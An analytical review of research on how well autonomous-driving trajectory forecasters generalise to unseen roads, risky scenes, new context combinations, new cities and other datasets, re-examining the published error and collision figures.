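Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, split Argoverse mainly by the shape of the road. They described each recording with 21 features, such as the angle of the lane's turn, compressed these to two numbers, and used a clustering program to sort the recordings into ten groups. The first seven groups supplied 179,002 recordings for training and validation, and the last three supplied 66,412 for testing. Clustering programs number groups arbitrarily, so the held-out roads are not necessarily rarer or more complex than the others.

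The table shows the minFDE of five forecasters predicting three seconds ahead. The last column shows the rise in minFDE after a change of coordinates that the researchers propose as a remedy.

| Forecaster | Seen roads (m) | Unseen roads (m) | Rise | Rise with lane coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.39 | 3.75 | 170% | 18% |
| LSTM | 4.42 | 4.73 | 7% | 1% |
| WIMP | 1.12 | 1.25 | 12% | 2% |
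| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.16 | 5% | 2% |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.38 | 15% | 2% |

The nearest-neighbour method bases its forecast on how similar tracks in the training data continued, so it does badly when there are none. For WIMP, LaneGCN and HiVT, error rises by 6 to 18 cm, which would rarely matter to a planner.

The remedy is to describe a vehicle's position in *Frenét coordinates*, which are its distance $s$ along the centre of its lane and its offset $d$ to the side. A car that keeps to the middle of its lane has a steadily growing $s$ and a $d$ near zero, whether the lane is straight or curved, so a new bend looks much like an old one. A program chooses the lane by comparing the position and shape of the car's recent track with those of each centreline.

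With these coordinates, HiVT's error fell from 1.38 m to 1.26 m on unseen roads and rose from 1.21 m to 1.24 m on seen ones. The coordinates remove differences in road shape and nearly close the gap, so those differences probably caused most of it. But bends may be harder to forecast in ordinary coordinates even for a forecaster trained on them, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap was due to unfamiliarity.

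### Danger that someone avoided

*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) aims to find scenes that look calm because a driver reacted early, by considering what would have happened if nobody had reacted. For example, a driver who sees a van about to merge may ease off the accelerator early. The recording shows two vehicles moving calmly, although they might have collided if the driver had been looking at a phone.

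They first compute risk features for every road user, such as speed and acceleration, and for every pair, such as the time until the two would collide. All features are expressed so that a larger value means more risk. If $v_i$ is the list of features for road user $i$ and $v_{ij}$ the list for the pair $i$ and $j$, the score of road user $i$ is

$$T_i=\mathbf w_{\text{ind}}\cdot\max_t v_i(t)+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf w_{\text{soc}}\cdot\max_t v_{ij}(t),$$

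where the $\mathbf w$ are fixed weights. The program then replaces the future of road user $i$ with one in which it continues along its lane at constant speed, while everyone else moves as recorded. It recomputes $T_i$ and keeps the larger of the two values. The score of the scene adds up these values, giving more weight to road users near those the forecaster has to predict, and adjusts the total for the number of road users present.

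The researchers scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes and held out the highest-scoring 20%. They also made a random split and one based on the clustering method of Ye and colleagues. The table shows results for MTR, which was the leading forecaster on the Waymo benchmark at the time. The collision rate is the average number of times a forecast path hits the true path of another road user.

| Split | ADE, seen → unseen (m) | FDE, seen → unseen (m) | Collision rate, seen → unseen |
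|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 → 0.73 | 1.58 → 1.59 | 0.062 → 0.061 |
| Clusters | 0.69 → 0.71 | 1.50 → 1.55 | 0.060 → 0.051 |
| Safety score | 0.72 → 0.74 | 1.59 → 1.59 | 0.044 → 0.100 |

On the safety split, MTR predicted positions almost as accurately as before, but its forecasts collided more than twice as often. This is partly because the score is higher for scenes in which road users come close to each other, where a 1 m error is more likely to cause a predicted collision. The recorded tracks also overlapped more often in the held-out scenes (0.017) than in the others (0.005), probably because of very close passes and small position errors rather than crashes. With these overlaps subtracted, MTR's collision rate still rises from 0.039 to 0.083.

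The safety split therefore finds scenes in which normal forecast errors are more dangerous, rather than scenes with larger errors. This result is useful because ADE and FDE would not have shown it, but it is weak evidence that a lack of such scenes in training made the forecasts worse.

Scoring scenes by what would have happened if nobody had reacted also contributed less than one might expect. When Stoler and colleagues scored scenes only by their recorded motion, the collision rate rose by 115% from seen to unseen scenes, compared with 127% for the full method.

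Three changes together reduced MTR's collision rate on the unseen scenes from 0.100 to 0.086: giving risky situations more weight in training, adding the what-if score to the network's input, and training the network to give more confidence to paths that avoid collisions. The changes also raised its FDE on those scenes from 1.59 m to 1.91 m. Adding Frenet coordinates, which had nearly closed the gap between differently shaped roads, only reduced the collision rate in these dangerous encounters to 0.099.

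### New combinations of familiar contexts

A forecaster's training data may include cars turning left and cars driving near cyclists, but no car turning left near a cyclist. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) tested this kind of gap, which checking one feature at a time can miss.

They described each road user to be forecast by two contexts. The "ego" context covers the motion of that road user, which need not be the self-driving car, along with its lane and nearby signs and signals. The "social" context covers the positions and movements of the road users around it. Both contexts use only the recorded history, so the future that the forecaster must predict cannot influence the split, but SafeShift's score does use that future.

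Neural networks compress each description from a list of 346 or 1,443 numbers to 16 numbers. A clustering program then sorts the compressed descriptions into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts, which gives up to 121 pairs for each type of road user.

The researchers chose what to hold out by forecasting every track with a linear Kalman filter, a standard method that here extrapolates a track from its recent motion. They averaged the filter's final error at two, four and six seconds, then held out contexts, starting with those with the largest errors, until the test set was big enough. In the *open-world* setting, the training data includes none of the held-out contexts. In the *closed-world* setting, half of each held-out context's pairings return to the training data, which then includes every context in the test set but none of the tested pairs.

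The experiments used about 500,000 Waymo tracks and a version of MTR with only 2.5 million parameters. The errors are averages over several classes of Kalman difficulty, so that easy cases don't dominate the results.

| Setting | minADE, seen → unseen (m) | minFDE, seen → unseen (m) | Brier-FDE, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | 2.11 → 2.11 (+0.2%) | 4.63 → 4.99 (+7.8%) | 5.12 → 5.47 (+6.9%) |
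| Open-world | 1.97 → 2.12 (+7.8%) | 4.33 → 5.15 (+19.0%) | 4.82 → 5.65 (+17.4%) |

The three increases average 5.0% in the closed world and 14.7% in the open world. In both settings the Kalman filter's error was about 20% higher on the unseen tracks, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain why the open-world increase is about three times as large. A forecaster's error seems to rise much more when its training data lacks a context entirely than when the data includes the contexts but lacks a particular pairing of them.

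This is the most direct test of the argument that rare combinations of familiar things mislead forecasters, and the results support only a mild version of that argument. However, the contexts are coarse. A tram and a bus might fall into the same context, in which case a new combination involving the tram would count as familiar.

Stoler and colleagues also tried to improve the forecaster by adding a set of small networks, whose outputs it combines differently depending on the context, and by training it to predict the Kalman filter's error as a side task. They report that this reduced the gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%, but those figures compare the improved forecaster's unseen errors with the original's seen errors. Compared with its own seen errors, the improved forecaster's closed-world gap in minFDE grew from 7.8% to 9.8%, because its errors fell by 5% on seen pairs and by 3% on unseen ones.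 In the closed world, the changes therefore made it more accurate but no less sensitive to new combinations. Its open-world gap, measured the same way, shrank slightly, from 19% to 17%.

### Three splits of the same Waymo scenes

Each of these studies used its own split, so their results can't show whether a forecaster that copes with one shift also copes with another. Navarro and colleagues therefore split the same set of about 45,000 Waymo scenes in three different ways, each time using 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They also made a random split.

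| Split | Description of each scene | Scenes held out |
|---|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | Number of background agents | The 15% with the most, tested after deleting those agents |
| EgoSafeShift | SafeShift's risk score, recalculated from the ego vehicle's point of view | The 15% with the highest scores |
| Environments | How the parts of the map connect | The most distinct of ten clusters |

For Environments, the program turns the map into a graph and summarises its structure with a method called NetLSD. Suppose each node of the graph starts with one unit of heat, which then spreads along the connections. The summary records how much of that heat is still at its starting point after time $t$:

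$$h(t)=\sum_j e^{-\lambda_j t},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are numbers (the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix) that depend on its connections. Values at small $t$ reflect local structure, such as a single junction, and values at large $t$ reflect the layout as a whole.

After clustering the summaries, the program measures how distinct each cluster is by its *silhouette score*. If a scene's average distance is $a$ to the other scenes in its cluster and $b$ to those in the nearest other cluster, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Scores are close to 1 when a cluster is compact and far from the rest. The clusters with the highest scores become the test set.

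Navarro and colleagues tested Autobot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR, along with a naive baseline: a small neural network that receives only the ego vehicle's track, without a map or other road users. The next table gives minFDE in metres on seen and unseen scenes.

| Forecaster | Random | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.56 → 10.69 (+1%) | 11.36 → 12.76 (+12%) | 10.96 → 11.29 (+3%) | 8.04 → 7.68 (−5%) |
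| Autobot | 2.52 → 2.50 (−1%) | 2.63 → 3.34 (+27%) | 2.76 → 3.35 (+21%) | 2.53 → 3.46 (+37%) |
| SceneTransformer | 4.28 → 4.33 (+1%) | 4.43 → 5.45 (+23%) | 3.83 → 4.14 (+8%) | 3.88 → 4.56 (+17%) |
| Wayformer | 2.31 → 2.33 (+1%) | 2.43 → 2.94 (+21%) | 2.11 → 2.36 (+11%) | 2.72 → 2.93 (+8%) |
| MTR | 3.32 → 3.32 (0%) | 3.24 → 3.93 (+21%) | 3.19 → 3.52 (+11%) | 3.24 → 3.49 (+8%) |
| Mean rise | 0.6% | 21% | 11% | 13% |

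The mean increases include the naive baseline, which lowers them. For the four transformers alone, the mean increases are 23%, 13% and 17%, compared with 0.4% on the random split.

EgoSafeShift has the smallest mean rise in minFDE but the largest mean rise in collision rate, at 26%. The collision rate here is the share of scenes in which a forecast path comes within 25 cm of another road user's true path. Wayformer's rate, for example, rose from 0.052 to 0.066. As in SafeShift, the score selects scenes in which road users pass close to each other, so part of the rise in collision rate would occur even if the forecasts were equally good.

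Autobot's results need some caution because there may have been a problem in how it was set up. Its minADE is almost as large as its minFDE on the random split and exceeds it on EgoSafeShift, whereas the other forecasters' minADE is around 40% of their minFDE. Autobot's Brier-FDE is 0.69 higher than its minFDE on all eight sets of scenes. This difference equals $(1-\tfrac16)^2$, so Autobot almost certainly gave each of its six forecasts the same confidence. Its 37% rise has a large effect on the Environments average.

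The splits select mostly different test scenes. Navarro and colleagues measured the overlap between two test sets as the number of scenes in both divided by the number in at least one. Two random 15% samples would overlap by about 8%. Environments overlaps with each of the others by 9%, but BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift overlap by only 1%. Their overlap may be low because the risk score is roughly an average over the road users present, so a crowd of distant ones lowers it. If so, EgoSafeShift's test scenes are less crowded than its training scenes, and the split varies more than risk.

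### A quality score by hand

To compare forecasters across all the splits, Navarro and colleagues combine five error measures into a *quality* score. For each measure $m$, they divide the naive baseline's error by the forecaster's, once on seen scenes and once on unseen ones. They take the geometric mean of the two ratios and average the results over the five measures:

$$\text{quality}=\frac15\sum_m\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{naive}}_{\text{seen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{naive}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{unseen}}}} .$$

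A score of 1 means that a forecaster does no better than the baseline. For Wayformer on Environments, the minFDE term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8.042}{2.717}\cdot\frac{7.676}{2.934}}=\sqrt{2.960\times2.616}=2.78 .$$

The other terms follow in the same way.

| Measure | Naive, seen / unseen | Wayformer, seen / unseen | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-FDE | 8.409 / 8.054 | 3.200 / 3.452 | 2.48 |
| minFDE | 8.042 / 7.676 | 2.717 / 2.934 | 2.78 |
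| minADE | 2.699 / 2.709 | 1.040 / 1.145 | 2.48 |
| Miss rate | 0.677 / 0.723 | 0.455 / 0.498 | 1.47 |
| Collision rate | 0.050 / 0.046 | 0.053 / 0.053 | 0.90 |

The average is 2.02, which matches the published score. It doesn't show that Wayformer's forecasts collided with other road users slightly more often than those of a baseline that receives no information about them. Three of the five measures are closely related displacement errors, so the average gives accuracy much more weight than collisions.

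A forecaster can have a high quality score even when its errors grow under the shift. Wayformer scores 3.03 on the random split and 3.10 on BackgroundAgents, although its minFDE rose by 21% on the unseen scenes in BackgroundAgents. Its score went up because the baseline's errors also increased.

The *stability* score uses the same formula but replaces the baseline's errors with the forecaster's own errors on the random split. Averaged over the three shifted splits, the naive baseline is the most stable at 1.03, followed by MTR (0.99), SceneTransformer (0.97), Wayformer (0.95) and Autobot (0.84). The baseline is always wrong by about 10 m, so it has little accuracy to lose. Navarro and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading the two scores together.

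### Why simple roads made forecasts worse

All four transformers had larger errors on the held-out roads in the Environments test, which is surprising because those roads are mostly simpler than the ones in training. The training data covers dense city maps with crossing roads, multi-lane junctions and car parks. The test data consists largely of long, parallel lanes where vehicles mainly drive straight.

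Speed may be part of the explanation. Navarro and colleagues show a fast, straight road as a typical unseen scene and suggest that forecasters still have to predict braking and acceleration there. Over eight seconds, a car at 25 metres per second covers 200 m, so a 1% error in speed puts the forecast 2 m off by the end. At 10 metres per second, the same percentage error puts it 0.8 m off. Displacement error could therefore be higher on fast roads even for a forecaster trained on them.

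The naive baseline offers some evidence for unfamiliarity instead. Its minFDE was 5% lower on the unseen roads, so they were not harder for every forecaster. But the baseline has no map, so it cannot predict that a car will turn at the next junction, and it makes fewer of these mistakes on a road with few junctions. The transformers can use the map to predict turns, so a larger share of their error probably comes from speed. These roads could therefore be easier for the baseline but harder for the transformers even if unfamiliarity played no part.

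Testing a forecaster trained on the random split on the Environments test scenes would largely separate the two explanations, because its training data includes some of these roads. The researchers would first have to remove any test scenes it had trained on. Dividing the errors by the distance travelled would also help.

Collisions fell by 5% on average on the unseen roads, perhaps because fewer paths cross there. A forecast that is a few metres too far ahead in the correct lane may do little harm if the next car is 50 m away. The larger displacement errors on Environments therefore don't show that the forecasts became more dangerous.

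### Crowding and deletion

In BackgroundAgents, the test scenes are the most crowded recordings, but the researchers delete all the background agents before the test. The training scenes are less crowded and keep all their road users. A rise in error could therefore come from the kind of place where crowds occur, from the deletion, or from both.

The naive baseline never receives any other road users, so deleting them can't affect it. Its minFDE still rose by 12%, which must be due to the choice of scenes. The transformers' errors rose by 21% to 27%. If the choice of scenes affected them as much as the baseline, it would account for about half of their rise.

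The earlier deletion test by Roelofs and colleagues also suggests that deletion isn't the whole cause. Many forecasts in that test improved after the deletion, which partly cancelled the increases in error. On BackgroundAgents, the transformers' average minADE still rose by 23% to 35%. But deletion may matter more in crowded scenes, which lose far more road users because some contain several hundred background agents. Testing the crowded scenes before deletion and the less crowded ones after it would show the effect of each change.

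The collision rate fell by 34% to 39% for the three larger transformers, but this is even harder to interpret because deleting road users also removes possible collisions with them.

### One training run and overlapping scenes

Navarro and colleagues trained each forecaster once per split and attribute all the differences in their results to the shifts. This is doubtful, because every split divides the same scenes, so a forecaster's average error over seen and unseen scenes together should stay roughly the same. But the naive baseline's minFDE falls from about 10.6 m on the random split to about 8 m on both parts of Environments, while Wayformer's rises from 2.3 m to 2.7 m and 2.9 m. Keeping one kind of road out of training would hardly cut a forecaster's error by a quarter on all roads. Chance differences between training runs, or some other difference in the set-up, are more likely causes.

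The stability scores compare separate training runs, so small differences between them mean little. The gaps between seen and unseen scenes are more reliable because both errors come from the same trained forecaster. In all 12 combinations of transformer and shifted split, minFDE rose by at least 7.6% from seen to unseen scenes, whereas it changed by no more than 1.3% on the random split.

The models were also small. Navarro and colleagues reduced MTR from 60 million parameters to 27 million to save computation, and trained on only about 31,500 scenes. A full-sized model trained on far more data might have smaller gaps, since more data made forecasts steadier in the deletion tests.

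Another possible problem is that some scenes are near copies of each other. The labels for background agents exist only for Waymo's validation data. Roelofs and colleagues explain that each example in that data is a window of about nine seconds cut from a 20-second recording. Neighbouring windows overlap by five seconds, according to *KEMP* (2022). If one window is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the forecaster has already trained on about half of the future it must predict.

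Navarro and colleagues do not mention keeping windows from the same recording together. If they separated them, overlaps between training and test data would make errors look too small on the random split and on seen scenes. This effect would be weaker on unseen scenes, especially on Environments, because neighbouring windows usually show much the same map and so tend to fall on the same side of the split. Some of the measured gap would then come from having fewer near copies in the training data rather than from an unfamiliar kind of road.

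### Ordinary scenes and rare ones

A split keeps the test scenes out of the training data, but it doesn't ensure that they look ordinary to a driver. The five kinds of split differ in how ordinary their test scenes look, and none of the studies asked people to judge the scenes.

Environments comes closest to testing deceptive scenes, because few drivers would find a straight road with little cross traffic remarkable. It also reverses the usual example, in which a forecaster trained on straight roads is tested at a complex junction. Ye and colleagues' clusters probably contain many ordinary roads too, but the researchers chose the clusters without regard to how the roads look.

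SafeShift is designed to find hidden danger, but many of the scenes it holds out for testing seem visibly demanding. Stoler and colleagues describe U-turns, large and dangerous intersections, and many pedestrians and cyclists among the vehicles. A driver would slow down and pay attention in such places, even if they didn't seem strange.

The what-if question could be used on its own to look for calmer scenes. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that replaces one road user's future with motion at constant velocity and checks whether the risk score rises by more than a set amount. It found such a case in at least 70% of 5,000 Waymo scenes. In about half of these, the road user who failed to react was the ego vehicle. At that threshold, most of the recorded scenes contain hidden danger, so a useful test set would need a much stricter threshold. The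 researchers leave open whether forecasters fail silently in scenes that look normal but would become dangerous after a small change in behaviour.

LongComp selects the contexts in which a Kalman filter does worst. That filter goes wrong whenever a car brakes for a light or turns a corner, which people find ordinary, but also when a car swerves suddenly. The crowded recordings in BackgroundAgents would be familiar to anyone who drives in a city centre, but some may no longer look ordinary after the deletion, as in the earlier deletion tests.

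Whether the scenes are rare also depends on the dataset. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, describes its recordings as selected for interactive behaviour. Uneventful driving may therefore be less common in the dataset than on the road, and a random split of it is not a sample of everyday traffic. A quiet, straight road can be unusual for the forecaster because the dataset's builders selected for interactive scenes.

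A developer would rarely exclude every straight road from training. These tests measure how much forecasts worsen when researchers create such a gap on purpose. They don't show how often similar gaps remain in the much larger datasets that companies use.

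## Tests in other cities and on other datasets

When a company starts driving in a new city, everything from the road layout to local driving habits may change at once, whereas re-splitting a dataset creates a shift that the researchers chose. Researchers can imitate the move to a new city by training a forecaster on recordings from one place and testing it on recordings from another, instead of sorting individual scenes as Navarro and colleagues did. But datasets also differ in how companies record, clean and store them, and those differences can make a forecaster fail too.

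### From Moscow to Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. The scenes come from Moscow, Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia, Modiin and Tel Aviv in Israel, and Ann Arbor in the United States. The standard training set contains 388,406 scenes, all from Moscow without rain, sleet or snow. Of the 36,804 test scenes, 26,865 are also from Moscow in dry weather and serve as the baseline. The other 9,939 are shifted scenes from Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv in any weather. A separate development set has 9,569 shifted scenes from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin.

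The researchers tested two kinds of forecaster, behavioural cloning (BC) and a deep imitative model (DIM), each combining five networks trained from different random starting points. The table compares their errors on dry Moscow scenes with their errors on the shifted scenes, counting only the best of five forecasts over five seconds.

| Shifted scenes | Forecaster | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
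| Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | BC | 0.77 → 0.89 (+16%) | 1.62 → 1.98 (+22%) |
| Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | DIM | 0.72 → 0.79 (+9%) | 1.48 → 1.70 (+15%) |
| Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv | BC | 0.78 → 1.01 (+31%) | 1.64 → 2.28 (+39%) |
| Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv | DIM | 0.73 → 0.92 (+26%) | 1.49 → 2.00 (+34%) |

The errors grew about twice as much in Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv as in the other group, which is mostly Russian. The forecasters' uncertainty barely distinguished shifted scenes from Moscow ones, with an AUROC of 51% to 53%. *Forecasting the Past* later reached an AUROC of 71% with a different signal.

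The standard split changes the city and the weather together, but the city probably matters more. The published counts list only 2,057 scenes with rain, sleet or snow in the evaluation data from outside Moscow, so at least 79% of the shifted test scenes were dry. If DIM's minADE in the dry scenes had been the same as in Moscow, its minADE in the wet and snowy ones would need to be about 1.65 m, more than twice its Moscow value, to produce the observed average.

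It is less clear how much of the rise comes from unfamiliarity and how much from Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv being harder to forecast. The same dataset contains 19,349 training scenes from Ann Arbor and 5,276 from Tel Aviv that the standard split leaves unused. Adding them to the training set and repeating the test would show how much of the rise remains when the cities are familiar. The unused scenes of Moscow in rain and snow would similarly show the effect of weather alone.

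One city can be harder than another even for a forecaster trained on both. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested DIM on nuScenes, whose standard training set mixes Boston and Singapore. DIM's best-of-five ADE was 2.48 m in Boston and 2.95 m in Singapore, 19% higher. A large share of the 26% rise in Shifts could therefore come from harder scenes rather than unfamiliar ones.

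Yandex also sampled its recordings unevenly, favouring scenes in which its own forecaster had made mistakes and places where its cars drove less often. The errors are therefore not representative of average traffic in any of these cities.

### An ordinary street as a deceptive scene

A dry residential street in Ann Arbor is clearly "deceptive" in the second sense: the scene is fully visible and routine to people, but the training data lacked it. Nobody has moved a vehicle or bent the road to create it. A visitor from Moscow would notice the foreign signs but would still expect the car ahead to slow down for the junction. The forecaster's input contains only lanes and vehicles, arranged in ways that were rare or absent in Moscow, and doesn't show that the city is new.

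The snow scenes fit this meaning less well. Snow is also missing from the training data, but drivers notice it and take more care. The label "shifted" therefore groups scenes that look ordinary with scenes that are visibly different.

Shifts doesn't show that the ordinary streets caused the added error. Average error can rise by 26% because forecasts get slightly worse in every scene or much worse at a few unusual junctions, and nobody asked people to judge how ordinary the scenes looked. Comparing errors on matching manoeuvres would help, and the dataset's labels for turning, stopping and accelerating would make this fairly easy.

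Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of simulated driving tasks on unfamiliar road layouts. The simulator changes the roads but keeps the sensors and data format the same, so differences in those cannot explain a failure. The benchmark measures whether a driving system's uncertainty rises with its driving errors, how often the system completes a manoeuvre in a new scene, and how quickly it improves when an expert can step in. But it scores how the ego vehicle drives rather than forecasts of other vehicles, and simulated traffic lacks the local driving habits that vary between real cities.

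### Differences that come from the dataset

Shifts has an advantage over most tests in new cities because one company recorded all of it, with the same perception software, map format and rate of five frames a second. When a test moves a forecaster between datasets from different companies, the datasets also differ in several ways unrelated to driving.

- *Timing.* Besides the different lengths of history and forecast, frame rates vary. Argoverse 2 and Waymo have ten frames a second but nuScenes labels only two, so a ten-frame version of it must fill in most of the positions by interpolation.
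- *Maps.* Lane points are about 0.5 m apart in Waymo, about 1 m apart in nuScenes, and between 0.2 m and 2 m apart in Argoverse 2. Argoverse 2 also labels the lanes inside junctions, which Waymo does not.
- *Tracking noise.* Recorded positions jitter more in some datasets than in others. Argoverse 2 is noisier than Waymo.
- *Coverage.* *Mind the Noise* (2026) points out that the makers of Argoverse 2 combined observations from several cars after the drive. Its scenes therefore include objects up to 250 m away that a single car could not have detected.
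- *Choice of target.* Each dataset's makers decided which vehicles a forecaster must predict, and they looked for interesting ones in different ways.

*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) presents software that converts nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and other data into one format. The software cuts every recording to eight seconds, spaces lane points 0.5 m apart, and describes each vehicle by its position, speed and heading in two dimensions. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) went further for two datasets by discarding map information that only one of them has. The table shows which differences each study removes.

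| Difference | Shifts | UniTraj | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Same throughout | Matched, partly by interpolation | Matched |
| Map | Same format | Same spacing and format | Only elements found in both |
| Tracking noise | Same perception software | Not removed | Not removed |
| Choice of target | Same procedure | Each dataset's own targets, vehicles only | One fully observed target per scene, from each dataset's own list |

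### Between Argoverse 2 and Waymo

Yao and colleagues used five seconds of history and a 4.1-second forecast for both datasets, the longest forecast that Waymo's recordings allow after that much history. This left 472,235 training scenes from Waymo and 199,908 from Argoverse 2. They compared QCNet, Forecast-MAE and two versions of their own forecaster, EP, which describes tracks and lanes as smooth polynomial curves instead of long lists of points. EP-F focuses on the target vehicle during training, while EP-Q learns equally from all vehicles in the scene.

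They expected forecasters trained on the larger Waymo dataset to transfer better, but all of them did badly on Argoverse 2. The next table gives minFDE over six forecasts. The last column comes from their earlier study, in which they trained the same designs on Argoverse 2.

| Forecaster | Parameters | Waymo-trained, tested on Waymo | Waymo-trained, tested on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse-trained, tested on Argoverse 2 |
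|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.70 m | 1.21 m (+74%) | 0.70 m |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 0.83 m | 1.37 m (+65%) | 0.79 m |
| EP-F | 0.35 million | 0.83 m | 1.33 m (+62%) | 0.87 m |
| EP-Q | 0.35 million | 0.80 m | 1.20 m (+49%) | 0.92 m |

The last column makes it possible to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, which the re-splitting studies could not do. If Argoverse 2 were simply harder, a forecaster trained on it would also do badly there. When trained on Argoverse 2, QCNet has an error of 0.70 m there, the same as on Waymo, so nearly all of its 0.52 m gap comes from training on a different dataset. For EP-Q, training on a different dataset accounts for 0.27 m of the 0.39 m gap. The matching did not remove differences in noise and target choice, so these amounts include their effects as well as those of differences in driving.

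### Why one direction looked harder than the other

EP-Q seemed to transfer almost perfectly from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, where the average error of its top forecast was about 2% lower than on Argoverse 2 itself. When EP-Q was trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, the same error rose by 78%.

Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that Waymo became too easy when they lengthened its history from 1.1 to 5 seconds. Waymo's makers chose vehicles that would do something interesting after the first second, and with a longer history much of that behaviour is already in the past. To check this, they compared each vehicle's real movement with constant velocity:

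$$\mathbf d=\frac{\text{displacement over 4.1 s, ahead and to the side}}{\text{starting speed}\times 4.1\text{ s}} .$$

A vehicle that holds its speed and direction has $\mathbf d=(1,0)$, and one that brakes and covers only half that distance has $(0.5,0)$. With the longer history, the values clustered more closely around $(1,0)$, as the first explanation predicts. The second suggested explanation is that a forecaster trained on Waymo's cleaner tracks may perform poorly on the noisier ones in Argoverse 2. The paper leaves both explanations open because its experiments could not vary difficulty and noise separately.

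Their own figures point to a simpler answer for EP-Q. The table gives the ADE of its top forecast for all four combinations.

| | Tested on Waymo | Tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Waymo | 0.82 m | 1.46 m |
| Trained on Argoverse 2 | 1.14 m | 1.16 m |

When forecasters are compared on the same scenes, down each column of the table, the penalty for training on the other dataset is almost equal, at 0.32 m on Waymo and 0.30 m on Argoverse 2. The results across the rows are lopsided because Argoverse 2 is harder for EP-Q even with local training. This difference hides the penalty when a forecaster trained on Argoverse 2 is tested on Waymo, and doubles the apparent gap when one trained on Waymo is tested on Argoverse 2. This supports the idea that the two tasks differ in difficulty, but the results can be explained without assuming that easy training data makes a forecaster fragile.

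Forecast-MAE's error rose by nearly the same amount in both directions. Since its locally trained error is 0.10 m higher on Argoverse 2, the same calculation gives a penalty about 0.2 m smaller for training on Waymo. For this forecaster, Waymo, the larger dataset, may have been the better one to transfer from.

### When constant velocity beats a network

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report much larger failures in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*. They trained MTR on either Waymo or Argoverse, tested it on the other dataset, and compared it with a constant-velocity rule. All figures are minADE in metres.

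| Training → test | MTR trained locally | MTR transferred | Constant velocity | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → Argoverse | 0.41 | 6.85 | 3.27 | 3.05 |
| Argoverse → Waymo | 0.75 | 5.03 | 6.57 | 4.41 |

On Argoverse, the transferred network did worse than the rule even though it had six attempts per vehicle and the rule had one. (The paper's text names the opposite direction, but its results table has the rule winning here.)

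The *router* is a second network that receives the scene and both forecasts, then picks the forecast it scores higher. Li and colleagues trained it alongside MTR, using the forecasts MTR produced throughout its training. These went from poor to good, so the router learned from many cases in which the rule was better and many in which it was worse. A simpler method, which switched to the rule whenever the forecasts of three separately trained copies of MTR differed too much, reached only 4.19 m on Argoverse.

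The router beat both of its components in both directions. On Argoverse, however, using constant velocity for every vehicle would have achieved 94% of the router's improvement over MTR. The router is useful because it doesn't require knowing in advance which forecaster will fail. On familiar data, its forecasts were only slightly worse than those of MTR alone. But it can't do better than the best forecast available to it, and its error on Argoverse was therefore still more than seven times that of a locally trained MTR.

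The failure is suspiciously large, and differences in driving between American cities are unlikely to account for it. MTR's minADE grew 17-fold on Argoverse, while QCNet's only about doubled on Argoverse 2 after Yao and colleagues had matched their datasets. Wayformer, a different network, had almost the same error as MTR (6.88 m), which suggests that the cause lies in the data they shared. Li and colleagues state that the input format was the same. But they give eight seconds as their default forecast length, and they cite the first release of Argoverse, whose scenes last only five seconds in total. They do not explain how they reconciled the two.

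A study of merging traffic has a similar problem. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) applied a forecaster trained on the US highways in NGSIM to a Chinese expressway, and its forecasts for one second ahead were off by 7.08 m on average. A constant-velocity forecast would be that far off only if the vehicle accelerated at about 14 m/s², which is far beyond what ordinary cars can do. Constant velocity must therefore have been much more accurate, and the forecaster's error is more likely to come from a mismatch in units, coordinates or frame rate than from differences in how people drive in China.

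Extra training on tracks from another section of Chinese expressway, with a different layout, cut the one-second FDE to 1.43 m. That section supplied only 1,041 vehicles, 70% of them for training. Recovery with so little data is consistent with the forecaster mainly having to adjust to a new format.

### Larger models and pooled data

Larger networks do not reliably narrow the gap. QCNet has 22 times as many parameters as EP-Q and was more accurate on Waymo, but on Argoverse 2 the two Waymo-trained forecasters were about equal, at 1.21 m and 1.20 m. The comparison is slightly unfair to QCNet, because Yao and colleagues ran out of memory and had to limit it to the 50 road users and 80 map elements nearest the ego vehicle. Combining networks didn't narrow the gap on Shifts either. Using five BC networks instead of one lowered minFDE by about 6% both in Moscow and in the new cities, which left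 the gap at roughly 40%.

Pooling data from many places has more support. Feng and colleagues combined over two million samples from 1,337 hours of driving in 15 cities, and a forecaster trained on the pool took first place on the nuScenes leaderboard without any change to its design. They credit the variety of the data as well as its volume. The pool included nuScenes itself, though, so the result shows that other cities' data can improve forecasts in a familiar place, but not how the forecaster would do in a city it wasn't trained on.

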